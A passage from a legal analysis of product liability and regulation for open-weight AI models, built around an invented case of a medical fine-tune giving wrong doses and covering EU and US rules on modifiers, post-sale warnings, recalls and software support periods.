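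Showing that publication was careless is harder. Better locks on an anthrax store deprive the public of very little, because the public has no everyday use for anthrax. The equivalent precaution for a published model may be to keep it private, and a court would have to weigh the public benefits lost. *Stevens* is therefore most persuasive for a model that could help somebody kill many people, and much less persuasive for an ordinary language model that gives poor medical advice. Courts outside Florida also do not have to follow it.

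### When a modifier becomes a manufacturer in Europe

Under Article 13 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer's liability does not shrink because somebody else's act contributed to the damage. Recital 55 gives the example of a person who exploits a security flaw. But the product must be defective, and a court judges this partly by the product's reasonably foreseeable use. Such use includes some misuse, such as a mistake by a machine operator who loses concentration. It probably also includes asking a general chatbot about a child's dose of medicine. It probably does not include retraining a model to help design weapons, unless the public is entitled to expect a model to resist such retraining. Researchers have not yet found a reliable way to make open-weight models resist it.

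Article 8(2) has a separate rule for people who change a product. Anyone who substantially modifies it outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it commercially, becomes a manufacturer with the same strict liability. Whether a modification is substantial depends first on product safety law. If that law sets no threshold, the modification must meet two conditions:

- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
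- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of an existing one or increases the risk.

In the medication case, the modifier turned a general model into a health adviser, which changes its purpose and probably increases the risk. But if the company's risk assessment had foreseen medical versions, the first condition would not be met, and the modifier would not become a manufacturer under this rule. The modifier's status would then depend, awkwardly, on how thorough the company was. A commercial modifier might still count as a manufacturer under the Directive's general definition, which includes anyone who develops a product or presents it under their own name.

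The company has a defence if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the model on the market. It loses that defence if the defect comes from a substantial modification within its control, and the Directive's definition of control includes authorising or consenting to a modification. Open licences expressly allow anyone to modify the model, so a patient could argue that this permission counts as authorisation and makes the company liable for defects that strangers introduce.

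The company would reply that a general licence does not approve any particular change. It could cite Recital 18, under which a manufacturer does not consent to the addition of a component merely by making it technically possible or by failing to prohibit it. This reply is not conclusive, because a licence gives permission. Still, on the patient's reading, Article 8(2) would almost never apply to open-weight models, since nearly all fine-tuning would count as within the developer's control. A court would more likely look for specific approval, for example if the company had recommended the health version on its own website.

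A modifier who is treated as a manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect lies in a part of the product that the modification did not affect. Someone who fits new brakes to a car can readily prove this about an old steering fault. It is harder to prove for a model, because fine-tuning can change weights throughout it. Some methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on, but the answers still depend on both.

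In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg suggest a more practical way to divide responsibility by running the same tests on the original and the modified model. If only the modified version gives dangerous doses, the modifier is liable. If the original also gives them often enough to be statistically significant, its developer is liable. If the modifier made an existing fault worse, both may be liable. Open-weight release helps because any expert can download the original and repeat the tests.

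But the comparison can understate the developer's responsibility. Even harmless fine-tuning can weaken safety training, so the original model may pass every test and still be a poor base for others to build on. Hacker and Holweg accept that a developer may be liable for failing to guard against foreseeable alteration, and cite a 1995 Ohio decision that failing to design against foreseeable misuse can be a design defect.

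### The one-third threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, the "provider" of a general-purpose model must document it and, for the most capable models, manage its risks. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2025) issued in July, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, its potential for large-scale harm). The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modifier used more than a third as much computation as went into training the original model.

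The company in the invented case used 6×10²⁴ operations, so the threshold is 2×10²⁴. A typical fine-tune falls far below this. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights and the company trained it on 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A common rule of thumb estimates the operations by multiplying the number of weights by the number of tokens and then by six, which gives 6×10²⁴. If the modifier then fine-tunes all the weights on 100,000 health conversations of about 1,000 tokens each, or 100 million tokens in total, the same rule gives 6×10¹⁹ operations.

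| | Operations | Compared with the fine-tune |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6×10²⁴ | 100,000 times as many |
| Threshold of one third | 2×10²⁴ | about 33,000 times as many |
| Threshold if the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure | about 3.3×10²² | about 550 times as many |
| The health fine-tune | 6×10¹⁹ | |

The third row comes from a fallback rule that the law firm Freshfields describes. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the compute used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. In this example, if the company keeps its training figures secret, the threshold for modifying an ordinary model is about 60 times lower than normal. The health fine-tune is still far below that lower threshold. To reach the normal one, the modifier would need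 more than three trillion tokens of training text.

This outcome is intentional. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances and that most fine-tuning will not make them providers. A hobbyist or a small clinic can adapt a model without taking on a large company's paperwork. *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, calls the threshold indicative, which leaves some room to argue about unusual cases.

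The computing power used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its behavior has changed, though. Ramakrishnan cites work by Pranav Gade and colleagues, who cheaply removed the safety training from a version of Meta's Llama 2. Hacker and Holweg cite research on "emergent misalignment", in which a little fine-tuning makes a model misbehave in unexpected ways. They imagine an organization that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If the organization does not count as a provider, nobody has to assess the risks of the new version, because the original developer did not make it and may not know it exists.

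The same gap exists for the health version. The company remains the provider of the model it published, and nobody is the provider of the altered one, although a deployer that sells it for medical use may have separate duties for the finished app. Even though the modifier is not a provider, it could be a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, whose definition of a substantial modification does not mention computing power.

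### Hacker and Holweg's alternative

Hacker and Holweg argue that the AI Act is itself product safety law, so its concept of a substantial modification should also decide who becomes a manufacturer under Article 8(2). If a court accepted this and also applied the one-third threshold, almost nobody who fine-tunes a model would become a manufacturer by that route. Their proposal avoids this by also replacing the threshold with a broader test.

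Under the "compute and consequence scanning" test, a modifier becomes a provider by crossing the one-third compute threshold or by creating a major new risk, however little compute that takes. To find such risks, the modifier considers who the change could harm. The method borrows from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to rank possible failures by severity, likely frequency and ease of detection. Fine-tuning on well-chosen industrial data would not normally make the modifier a provider, but fine-tuning on hate speech or heavily biased data would, as would changing the weights to remove a model's refusals.

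The fine-tune in the medication case looks risky on all three measures, because a wrong dose can kill, the health version is popular, and a patient is unlikely to notice the mistake. Hacker and Holweg also discuss a chatbot that gave suicidal advice after its developer left psychological warning signs out of its fine-tuning. They classify that change as substantial. By analogy, the modifier in the medication case would probably become a provider, even though the fine-tune used only a tiny fraction of the original computing power.

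Comparing the two versions could change the answer. If the original model made even more mistakes about doses, the fine-tuning reduced the danger, and the modifier has a good argument that the change was not substantial. The severity of a possible injury does not decide the matter by itself. Hacker and Holweg describe a maintenance assistant that endangers workers by consulting outdated manuals. They would leave that case to tort law, because the fault lies in the choice of documents and the model itself has not changed.

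This test catches dangerous changes that the Commission's threshold misses, but it is harder to apply. Modifiers would assess their own work and have an interest in finding no major risk. An amateur may not know enough to recognise one, and might learn only after someone is injured that the law required much more. Hacker and Holweg acknowledge the burden on small firms and propose simpler checks and standard forms for them. They also admit that their legal argument rests on analogy, since the AI Act's express rule on substantial modification covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether the analogy holds.

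Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would also consider how much a model's behavior has changed and whether somebody has adapted it for a high-risk use. Teichmann bases responsibility partly on control and partly on foreseeability. For open weights, these support different conclusions, because a developer can foresee modified versions that it cannot supervise. If the modifier became a provider, the developer would still have its duties as provider of the original model.

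### California's vetoed bill

California's legislature tried to settle developers' responsibility for modified copies of their models in Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the following month. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Before releasing one, its developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

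That duty extended to "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with fewer than 3×10²⁵ operations. A person who used at least that many, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model. The threshold was 30 percent of the smallest amount of training the bill covered, which is close to the European threshold. An altered version that falls below the European threshold has no provider of its own, whereas the California bill required the original developer to anticipate alterations below its threshold and guard against them before release.

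Under the bill, developers had to be able to shut down their models, but only the copies and derivatives they still controlled. A company that published its weights could have broken the law by publishing them without reasonable safeguards against what strangers might do, but not merely by being unable to shut down a stranger's copy.

Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The invented case supports his objection. The company's model used about one-seventeenth of the training needed for the bill to apply, so neither the company nor the modifier would have had any duty under it.

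## Must a maker warn about or recall a product it no longer controls?

A developer that took reasonable care when it published a model may still learn of a danger later, when it can no longer reach the copies. Makers of cars, farm machinery and snow blowers have faced the same problem for decades. American courts have mostly decided that such a maker may have to warn people but does not have to recall the product.

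### The Buick brakes

The duty to warn after sale goes back to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Comstock v. General Motors Corp* (1959). Soon after the 1953 Buicks came out, dealers found that the power brakes could fail suddenly because a faulty seal let the brake fluid escape. General Motors gave dealers free repair kits and told them to fix any affected car that came in, but nobody told the owners. An assistant service manager at one dealership testified that Buick had not allowed him to write to them, and called the matter "a hush thing". In January 1954, an owner whose brakes had failed brought his car to that dealership. The same manager forgot about the brakes and drove the car into a mechanic, Robert Comstock, who lost his leg.

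Buick's general service manager said that contacting owners was the dealers' job and that the company didn't know who all the owners were. He admitted that the company hadn't tried to find out. The court held that General Motors had to use all reasonable means to warn buyers once it discovered the hidden defect, even if it had designed and tested the brakes carefully. Because the dealership's carelessness was foreseeable, it did not excuse General Motors. The owner's knowledge that his brakes had failed did not excuse the company either, because an earlier warning would probably have led him to repair them in time.

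A developer that publishes weights could not simply repeat Buick's excuse. But General Motors had dealers who, according to the assistant manager, usually sent owners registered letters about such problems. Most developers have no comparable way to reach the people who download their models.

### The four conditions

Many other states followed Michigan, and in 1998 the American Law Institute set out the duty in § 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*. A commercial seller or distributor is liable for harm caused by its failure to warn after sale if a reasonable person in its position would have given a warning. A reasonable person would do so when four conditions are met:

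- The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk to people or property.
- The seller can identify the people to warn and can reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk.
- A warning can effectively reach those people, and they can act on it.
- The risk is serious enough to justify the burden of warning.

These conditions respond to a fear that the duty would never end. *Analyzing Manufacturers' Duties with Respect to Post-Sale Safety Improvements* (Ross, 2003) quotes two of the drafters, Henderson and Twerski, who called post-sale warnings "timeless" and a "monster duty".

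The second condition has caused the most trouble. *John A. Lewis vs. Ariens Company* (2001), decided by the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, concerned a man who lost four fingers to a snow blower that Ariens had sold in 1966. He had bought it second-hand in 1982, years after studies described similar accidents. The court adopted the principles of § 10 but ruled that Ariens owed him no warning, because he belonged to a group "too diffuse and too large" for a manufacturer to identify. In *Lewis v. Ariens Co* (2000), an earlier ruling in the same dispute, the Massachusetts Appeals Court had pointed out that a maker can encourage its first buyers to register but has no similar contact with people who buy from them. It also thought that some dangers might be so urgent and widespread that a maker would have to warn second-hand owners through the internet and the press.

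A maker that could have found its users has a weaker defence for not warning them. In the Iowa Supreme Court case *Lovick v. Wil-Rich* (1999), a cultivator's folding wing fell on a farmer when he removed a safety pin. Wil-Rich had made about 35,000 of these cultivators and had received reports of similar accidents since 1983. That year, its competitor Deere began tracing the owners of a similar cultivator and offering them a safety latch. Wil-Rich learned of Deere's programme in 1987 but didn't start its own until 1994, mainly because it found owners hard to locate. The jury awarded more than $2 million.

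The Iowa court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jury about the four conditions. It said the burden of warning can change radically once a maker "no longer has control over the product". But it let the next jury hear about Deere's programme. A developer that says its users are anonymous could similarly be compared with a competitor that asks for an email address before each download.

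The maker need not know the injured person if it knows somebody who could have protected them. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), a federal district court case in New Hampshire, a man was seriously injured when he fell off the back of a golf car at a racetrack. Textron, the manufacturer, had sold the car to a dealer, which leased it to the racetrack. Textron knew that the dealer owned the car, and the dealer used to ask Textron for replacement warning stickers. Three years before the accident, the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its golf cars. A Textron lawyer asked for more details but apparently didn't pass the request on within the company. The judge found that there was evidence for the conditions in § 10 and allowed the claim to go to trial.

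Smith (2013), in *Proximity-Driven Liability*, argues that the Restatement's view of warnings as difficult and expensive partly reflects a time before the modern web. In Smith's view, a seller's duties could grow as it gains information about its products, access to their users and control over their use. Releasing a model's weights reduces all three, although the developer can still publish a notice cheaply online. Smith's argument therefore supports a stronger duty for a developer that hosts its model than for one that only publishes the weights.

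### Recalls

The Restatement imposes a much narrower duty to recall than to warn. Under § 11, a commercial seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order made under a statute or regulation specifically requires the recall and the seller fails to carry it out with reasonable care, or if the seller starts a recall voluntarily and conducts it carelessly. The Restatement justifies this limit on the grounds that makers would otherwise face incalculable costs whenever they made a product line safer, and that government agencies can judge the consequences of a recall better than courts.

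The Michigan Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Cincinnati Inc* (1995) shows the difference between warning and recall. In 1964, Cincinnati Incorporated built a press brake, a machine that bends sheet metal. Michael Gregory crushed his thumb in it in 1986. He argued that the company should have fitted guards to the machine during those 22 years. The trial judge told the jury that a maker who learns of a design defect after sale must take reasonable steps to correct it, and the jury awarded Gregory $1 million.

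The Michigan Supreme Court ordered a new trial and held that makers have no continuing duty to repair or recall their products. It distinguished the Buick case because that defect was hidden, whereas Cincinnati knew or should have known about the press brake's dangers when it designed the machine. If the 1964 design was careless, Gregory could recover for that without a continuing duty to repair or recall. If the design was reasonable by the standards of the time, making the company pay for later safety improvements would discourage it from inventing them.

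The court acknowledged a few exceptional cases, mostly about aircraft, in which a maker had taken on the duty or had a special, controlling relationship with the owner. In one, Bell Helicopter had decided to replace an older tail rotor system with a safer one, and an authorised Bell service station had control of the helicopter after the new system became available. Cincinnati had serviced the press brake twice and sent about thirty mailings on safety options, which the court considered far too little to fit these exceptions. A developer that only publishes weights has even less control than Cincinnati had.

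Bexis (2024), who writes from the defence side, lists decisions from dozens of states against a duty to recall. The list is good evidence of the general rule but makes it look more uniform than it is. For California, Bexis relies on a case about an over-the-counter medicine, where the federal drug regulator had decided that warnings were enough for the time being. Yet the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1223. Negligence* (2025), the state's standard jury instruction, allows a claim for failure to recall a product or retrofit it (fit a safety improvement after sale) if a reasonable maker would have done so. The instruction cites a 1972 decision in which a manufacturer had warned a machine's owners of the danger and offered to correct it for $500. The court ruled that a jury could still find the manufacturer careless for not doing more.

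| State | Duty to warn of a danger discovered after sale | Duty to recall or retrofit without a government order |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Yes, for a hidden defect that existed when the product was made | No, unless the maker took on the duty or has a controlling relationship |
| Iowa and Massachusetts | Yes, on the four conditions | No |
| New York | Yes, depending on the danger, the reports received and the burden | No |
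| Ohio | Yes, under a statute | Probably not |
| California | Yes | Yes, if a reasonable maker would have done it |
| Illinois | No, according to Bexis | No |
| Mississippi, Nebraska and Oklahoma | No, according to federal courts | No |

### Releases with no commercial purpose

A university that publishes a model purely for research would probably fall outside § 10, which covers only commercial distribution, but a more general rule might apply. Under § 39 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, a person whose earlier conduct, even if blameless, created a continuing risk of physical harm must take reasonable care to prevent or reduce that harm.

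Nora Freeman Engstrom, reviewing recent scholarship on this rule for Jotwell, an online law journal, adapts an example from an older Restatement. Mel lends his car to a neighbour on Friday, reasonably believing that it works. That evening his wife mentions that the brakes were sluggish, but Mel doesn't warn the neighbour. The brakes fail the next day and the neighbour is injured. Mel can be liable for failing to warn him, even though he lent the car for free and did nothing wrong in lending it.

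The duty under § 39 applies only if the harm is of a type characteristic of the original conduct. If someone takes a friend to a basketball game and the friend slips on the stairs, § 39 creates no duty to help, because going to a game creates no special risk of falling. Publishing a general language model creates a characteristic risk that people will rely on false answers. The developer would argue that a poisoning caused by a stranger's medical version of the model is a different risk. That argument is weaker if the developer promoted the model as a base for health applications.

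Even when § 39 applies, it requires only reasonable care, so a developer that can do nothing useful may satisfy it by doing nothing. Courts also seldom use it. In *The Paradox of Continuing Risk* (2025), Jonathan Cardi, Ashton Jenne and Chance Villarreal find that 31 jurisdictions have adopted the continuing-risk rule, but that courts often fail to mention it in cases where it seems relevant. An injured person could reasonably rely on the rule against a non-commercial developer, but could not be confident of winning.

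### The medication case

Assume that the company in the invented case released its model commercially, that the court treats software as a product, and that the case arises in a state that follows § 10.

By the eighth month, the company knows that a wrong dose could kill somebody, so the risk is substantial. But it can object that the dangerous product belongs to the modifier. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey 2024) argues that a developer may have to warn about dangers that others add to its model. It relies on *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that makers of turbines could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. That decision helps the patient only a little, because it concerned maritime law and equipment that required the added parts, whereas a language model works well without medical fine-tuning.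 The patient's claim is much stronger if the original model makes the same mistakes, because the danger then comes from the company's own product.

The company can identify only some of the people to warn. Most downloaders are anonymous, but the modifier has an account on the hosting site, and some deployers name the model in their apps or have asked the company for technical help. The site may also be able to notify users who logged in to download the model. Under an official comment on § 10, a warning need not go to the original buyers, as long as the people who receive it can reduce the risk. The company therefore doesn't need to find every patient if it can reach the firms whose apps they use. It can reasonably assume those firms are unaware of the problem unless somebody has already publicised it.

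The warning must also be specific enough to act on. A deployer would learn nothing new from a notice that AI can make mistakes. If the notice named the affected version, gave examples of the wrong doses and identified the questions that produce them, the deployer could switch off the feature or use another model. The modifier could correct the health version or take it down. If the company has given its download page to a foundation, it would have to ask the foundation to post the notice. When the system runs on a network of independent machines, the company could warn the owners publicly but could not make them stop running it.

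The burden is small compared with the danger. The company would have to write one notice, ask the hosting site to display it and contact the firms it knows. It would not need to inspect every modified version strangers have posted. On these facts a jury could easily find that the company should have warned the modifier and the known deployers. The company very probably has no duty to reach anonymous downloaders individually, though a public notice would reach some of them with almost no extra effort.

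A patient would still have to prove that a warning would have prevented the injury. This is easier to prove if the deployer has a record of acting promptly on warnings, and harder if it had ignored complaints from its own users.

Under § 11, the company would not have to recall the model unless a government agency with the legal power to order a recall did so. If the company voluntarily announced a recall but forgot to ask the main hosting site to remove the files, it could be liable for handling the recall carelessly. In California, a jury might ask whether a reasonable developer would have published a corrected version, so the company could face something like a duty to supply updates. Even there, the company would not be liable merely because it could not retrieve copies from strangers.

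### Does the duty discourage testing?

The company has a reason not to compare the original model with the health version. If the comparison shows that the original is also dangerous, the company has created evidence against itself and strengthened its duty to warn. Ramakrishnan argues that the prospect of tort liability can discourage AI developers from investigating and disclosing risks, which is especially worrying because society relies on developers to find them.

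The usual reply is that § 10 also applies to what the seller should have known, so a company that ignores a credible report cannot defend itself by saying it never confirmed the problem. Sharkey goes further and argues that liability brings out information about risks. Lawsuits over medicines have revealed unknown hazards and given manufacturers a reason to disclose risks promptly, and Sharkey expects liability to put similar pressure on AI developers to keep monitoring their models after release.

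Neither argument is fully convincing for open weights. According to another official comment on § 10, constantly monitoring products in use is usually too great a burden when nobody has alerted the seller to a risk, but sellers should investigate when they have reasonable grounds to suspect one, especially if the possible harm is great. Without usage records, a developer of published weights may have few grounds for suspicion and little legal reason to look for any. The comparison with medicines is also imperfect because federal law separately requires drug companies to watch for new hazards and update their labels.

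The reply is stronger once the company has received a report. In the eighth month it has reasonable grounds to suspect its own model, and the test is cheap. Refusing to run the test would look worse to a jury than running it and issuing a warning. But the duty gives the company little incentive to search for unreported dangers. Ramakrishnan and Sharkey both conclude that regulation before release should accompany liability afterwards.

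### The European safety regulation

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, requires manufacturers of consumer products to act when information in their possession gives them reason to believe that a product they placed on the market is dangerous. They must immediately correct the problem, withdraw the product from sale or recall it, as appropriate. They must also inform consumers and the authorities. Unlike § 11 of the American Restatement, the regulation can require a recall without a prior government order.

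The manufacturer must directly notify every affected consumer it can identify, using any customer data it holds. If it cannot reach them all, it must publish a clear notice through other channels, such as its website, social media or the press. Having a scattered group of users therefore changes how a European manufacturer must warn, whereas in Massachusetts it may remove the duty altogether. European manufacturers must also investigate complaints and accident reports, which makes it harder for them to deliberately avoid learning about dangers.

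It is less clear whether these rules cover a downloaded model. The regulation defines a product as an "item" that is meant for consumers or that consumers are likely to use, and the definition does not mention software. The regulation also tells manufacturers to consider a product's learning functions when they assess its safety, so it plainly covers software built into a toy or a household appliance, but it may not cover software supplied on its own. It applies to products supplied for free only if they are supplied in the course of a commercial activity. More specific EU safety laws take priority where they cover the same risk.

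In the medication case, the deployer's consumer app is a more likely candidate than the weights, although it may instead fall under the EU's medical device rules. The company could argue that it supplied a component to programmers, not an item to consumers. That argument weakens if the company also offers a simple installer that lets anyone run the model on a home computer.

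## Can a maker end its duties by ending support?

Cincinnati Incorporated could not fit new guards to a press brake without access to the machine, but a software company can often correct its product remotely by updating every device that runs it. The European Union's Product Liability Directive therefore makes manufacturers liable for some defects that arise after release, for as long as they keep control of the product. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires makers of digital products to deal with security flaws for a set number of years. Ending support can end some of these duties, but not others.

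### What counts as control

Wagner, a law professor in Berlin, sums up the principle behind the Directive as "liability follows control" in *Next Generation EU Product Liability* (2024). In Wagner's example, the software company should bear the cost of a self-driving car's accidents because it decides how fast the car goes and where, as a human driver does in an ordinary car. The 1985 directive tied liability to the day a product went on sale, because the owner might damage or neglect it afterwards. That made less sense once manufacturers could change products remotely after selling them.

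Under Article 4(5) of the new Directive, a manufacturer has control if it adds a component, supplies an update or modifies the product, or lets somebody else do so. It also has control if it can supply updates or upgrades, itself or through a third party, even if it chooses not to.

Suppose a company sells a program that calculates doses of medicine. The program is correct on the day of sale, but three years later doctors discover that one drug is dangerous at the usual dose. If the company no longer controls the program, it can argue that the defect arose after the sale. If it could still have updated the program, its position is worse in three ways:

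- Under Article 7(2)(e), a court judges the program by the safety people could expect when it left the company's control, not on the day of sale.
- Under Article 11(2), the company cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose later, if the defect consists in the lack of an update needed to keep the program safe.
- Under Article 11(1)(e), a company can normally avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time. That defence now has to cover the whole period of control, including the years after doctors learned of the danger.

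Recital 51 limits this liability. The company is not responsible if supplying or installing the update is beyond its control, for example because the owner ignores an update the company issued. A court may also reduce the compensation of injured people who carelessly failed to install an update.

The same recital states that the Directive does not oblige anyone to provide updates. Wagner calls this sentence a mystery, because a company that must pay damages for a missing update has, in effect, a duty to supply it. Freshfields thinks the Directive might effectively require manufacturers to keep products up to the latest safety standards. But users cannot rely on the Directive to demand an update before anyone is hurt. Wagner explains that they need a contract for that. The Directive also imposes no general duty to monitor products, warn users or carry out recalls, which remain matters for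 product safety law.

### Does a developer control downloaded weights?

A developer that has published a model's weights can nearly always publish a better version, but cannot make anyone use it. Whether this counts as control depends on what "the ability to supply software updates" means. No court has had to decide that yet, because the new rules are only just taking effect.

The wording favours a broad reading. Article 4(5) refers to supplying updates, not installing them, and recital 51 mentions supply and installation separately. People have long updated ordinary programs by downloading a new version to replace the old one, and a developer that posts corrected weights on the same page as the originals is supplying an update in much the same way. Freshfields also describes the test as whether the manufacturer can supply updates, although it has in mind AI systems that receive them directly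 over a network.

The purpose of the rule favours a narrower reading. According to recital 50, a product normally leaves the manufacturer's control when it goes on the market, and the exception exists because digital technology lets manufacturers keep control for longer. Recital 19 refers to a manufacturer that "retains" the ability to supply updates, which suggests a continuing connection to products already sold. If being able to publish a better version were enough to count as control, almost every software company still in business would control every program it had ever released. The Directive's rule on when a product leaves the manufacturer's control would then rarely apply to software. On this view, a new set of weights is a replacement product, and the old copy left the developer's control when somebody downloaded it.

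The broad reading fits the wording better, but a court might reasonably look at how the developer distributes corrections. If a company numbers its versions, announces fixes and supplies a tool that fetches the newest weights, it has kept a working way to update its model. The argument that control has ended is much stronger for a company that publishes one model for a single project and never returns to it.

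The developer has even less control over a version that somebody else has fine-tuned. The developer can release corrected weights for the original model, but this does not correct the modified version. Only the modifier can do that, usually by repeating the fine-tuning on the corrected weights and testing the result.

Under the broad reading, a developer that knows about a danger and could publish a correction must act. But even this reading does not make the developer answerable for every old copy. If it publishes an effective correction and a deployer ignores it, recital 51 supports the developer.

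### Time limits on claims

An injured person has three years to sue under the Directive. The period starts when the person knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that could be liable. The right to claim also expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, unless the person has already started proceedings.

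The ten-year period starts when the product is first supplied, not when the manufacturer gives up control. Small updates therefore do not extend it, even if the company issues them for fifteen years. But if the company substantially modifies the product, recital 58 treats the result as essentially a new product with its own ten-year period.

If the time limit runs only from a model's first publication, somebody who downloads the model nine years later has one year before the right to compensation expires. An injured person could argue that each download is a separate product, as each car from a factory is, but the Directive does not settle whether this applies to files that anyone can copy.

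### The Cyber Resilience Act's support period

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on manufacturers before anyone is harmed. It applies to commercially supplied "products with digital elements". The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives baby monitors, smartwatches, apps and computer programs as examples. An app built on a set of published weights plainly can be such a product, but it is less certain that the weights are one when published on their own.

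A manufacturer must choose a support period that reflects how long people are likely to use the product. It must consider what users reasonably expect and what the product is for, and it may consider the periods competitors offer. The minimum is five years, unless people will use the product for less time. A contact-tracing app for a pandemic may need support only until the pandemic ends. Operating systems and video-editing programs, which people often keep for longer, need more than five years. The European Commission can set minimum periods for particular types of product if manufacturers choose periods that are too short.

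AI developers might argue that models become obsolete within a year or two, which would justify a short support period. That is plausible for a chatbot that users can easily replace, but much less so for a model built into hospital software, because deployers may keep it for years to avoid testing a new one.

During the support period, the manufacturer must keep a list of the product's main software components, test the product's security regularly, fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates. Once it releases a fix, it must publish information about the vulnerability. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, even if support ends sooner.

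If the manufacturer has released a substantially modified version, it may correct only the newest one, provided that users of older versions can move to it for free and without paying to adapt their equipment. A developer could use this rule if its new model runs on the same computers as the old one. If the new model needs twice as much memory, many users would have to buy hardware, and the developer would have to keep correcting the old model.

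These duties concern security flaws, such as a weakness that lets an attacker extract patients' records from a health app. A model that recommends the wrong dose without an attack has a different kind of fault. Recital 50 leaves such dangers to other product safety laws and, where there are none, to the General Product Safety Regulation. This somewhat supports the view that that regulation's duties to warn and recall can cover consumer software supplied on its own.

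Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products that went on the market before then are exempt from the support period unless somebody substantially modifies them after that date. The reporting duties, which also cover older products, began on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, fuller details within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. It must also tell the affected users. A company that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

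### What remains when support ends

The duty to correct newly discovered security flaws ends with the support period. The manufacturer must state at the time of purchase the month and year when support will end, and must notify users when that date arrives if technically feasible. The article on reporting sets no end date. As it is worded, a manufacturer that learns in the eighth year, after support has ended, that criminals are exploiting a flaw in its product must still inform the authorities and users, although it no longer has to repair the flaw.

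Under Recital 61 of the Act, manufacturers should also consider releasing the source code when support ends, either to the public or to a company that promises to continue the security work, though they have no duty to do so. For a model whose weights are already public, the equivalent would be to release what outsiders still lack, such as the training code, the safety tests and records of the training data. With these, a university or a group of deployers would have a better chance of correcting the model.

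Liability for injuries can outlast the support period. The Directive bases control on the manufacturer's ability to supply updates, and a company does not lose that ability just because the support period ends. If a company ends support after five years but still has the staff and files needed to supply updates, it may be liable if a missing update causes an injury in the seventh year.

Under recital 30, a court deciding how much safety people can expect must consider the product's expected lifespan. If the company clearly announced the end of support and few people would normally still be using the product, the company can reasonably argue that the public is not entitled to expect further corrections. That argument is weaker if the company chose a short support period while knowing that people would rely on the product for much longer.

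The two laws also interact during the support period. Michot and Kristensen (2026) point out in *The New EU Product Liability Reform* that a court will presume a product defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements under the Cyber Resilience Act or the AI Act. The requirement must be meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the manufacturer may try to disprove the defect. A company that ignores a security flaw in the third year of support could therefore face a fine, as well as claims that are easier for the people harmed to prove.

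### Abandoned products

Second Sight, a Californian company, made retinal implants that gave some blind people a limited form of artificial vision. A camera mounted on glasses sent images to electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people had received an implant by the time *IEEE Spectrum* reported in 2022 that the company had run into financial trouble and stopped supporting them. Patients whose equipment broke had no reliable way to get it repaired, and some had to choose between keeping a useless device in their eye and having surgery to remove it.

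A statutory support period helps little if the company has no money to provide support. The Cyber Resilience Act, which does not cover medical devices, requires a manufacturer to tell the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes down. The notice gives users time to look for a replacement, but nobody has to keep the product working.

Other companies have disabled products while still in business. In 2016 Nest, a smart-home company owned by Google's parent, shut down the online service behind the Revolv hub, which controlled lights and other household devices, and the hubs stopped working. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, investigated but took no action, partly because Revolv had sold few hubs and Nest was offering refunds.

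Embodied, which made Moxie, an AI companion robot for children, announced in late 2024 that it was closing. The robot needed the company's servers to hold a conversation. Embodied then released software that let technically skilled owners run their own substitute server, which is close to what recital 61 recommends.

An abandoned model causes the opposite problem, because downloaded copies keep working after the developer loses interest. They also keep any dangerous fault that the developer discovered but did not correct, and their users may not notice that support has ended.

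Buyers often cannot find out in advance how long support will last. For the FTC's *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), staff searched the web pages of 184 connected products, from hearing aids to washing machines, for the length of software support or its end date. They allowed three minutes for each page and another three for a Google search.

| Result | Products | Share of 184 |
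|---|---|---|
| The product page gave no support period or end date | 163 | 88.6% |
| The product page gave some information | 21 | 11.4% |
| The Google search found some information | 60 | 32.6% |
| The Google search found none | 124 | 67.4% |

For 30 of the 163 products whose product pages didn't say how long support would last, the search found that information elsewhere on the manufacturer's website. Even a stated period could be unreliable. One manufacturer promised "lifetime" support for a device on one page of its website but said on another that security updates had stopped in 2021.

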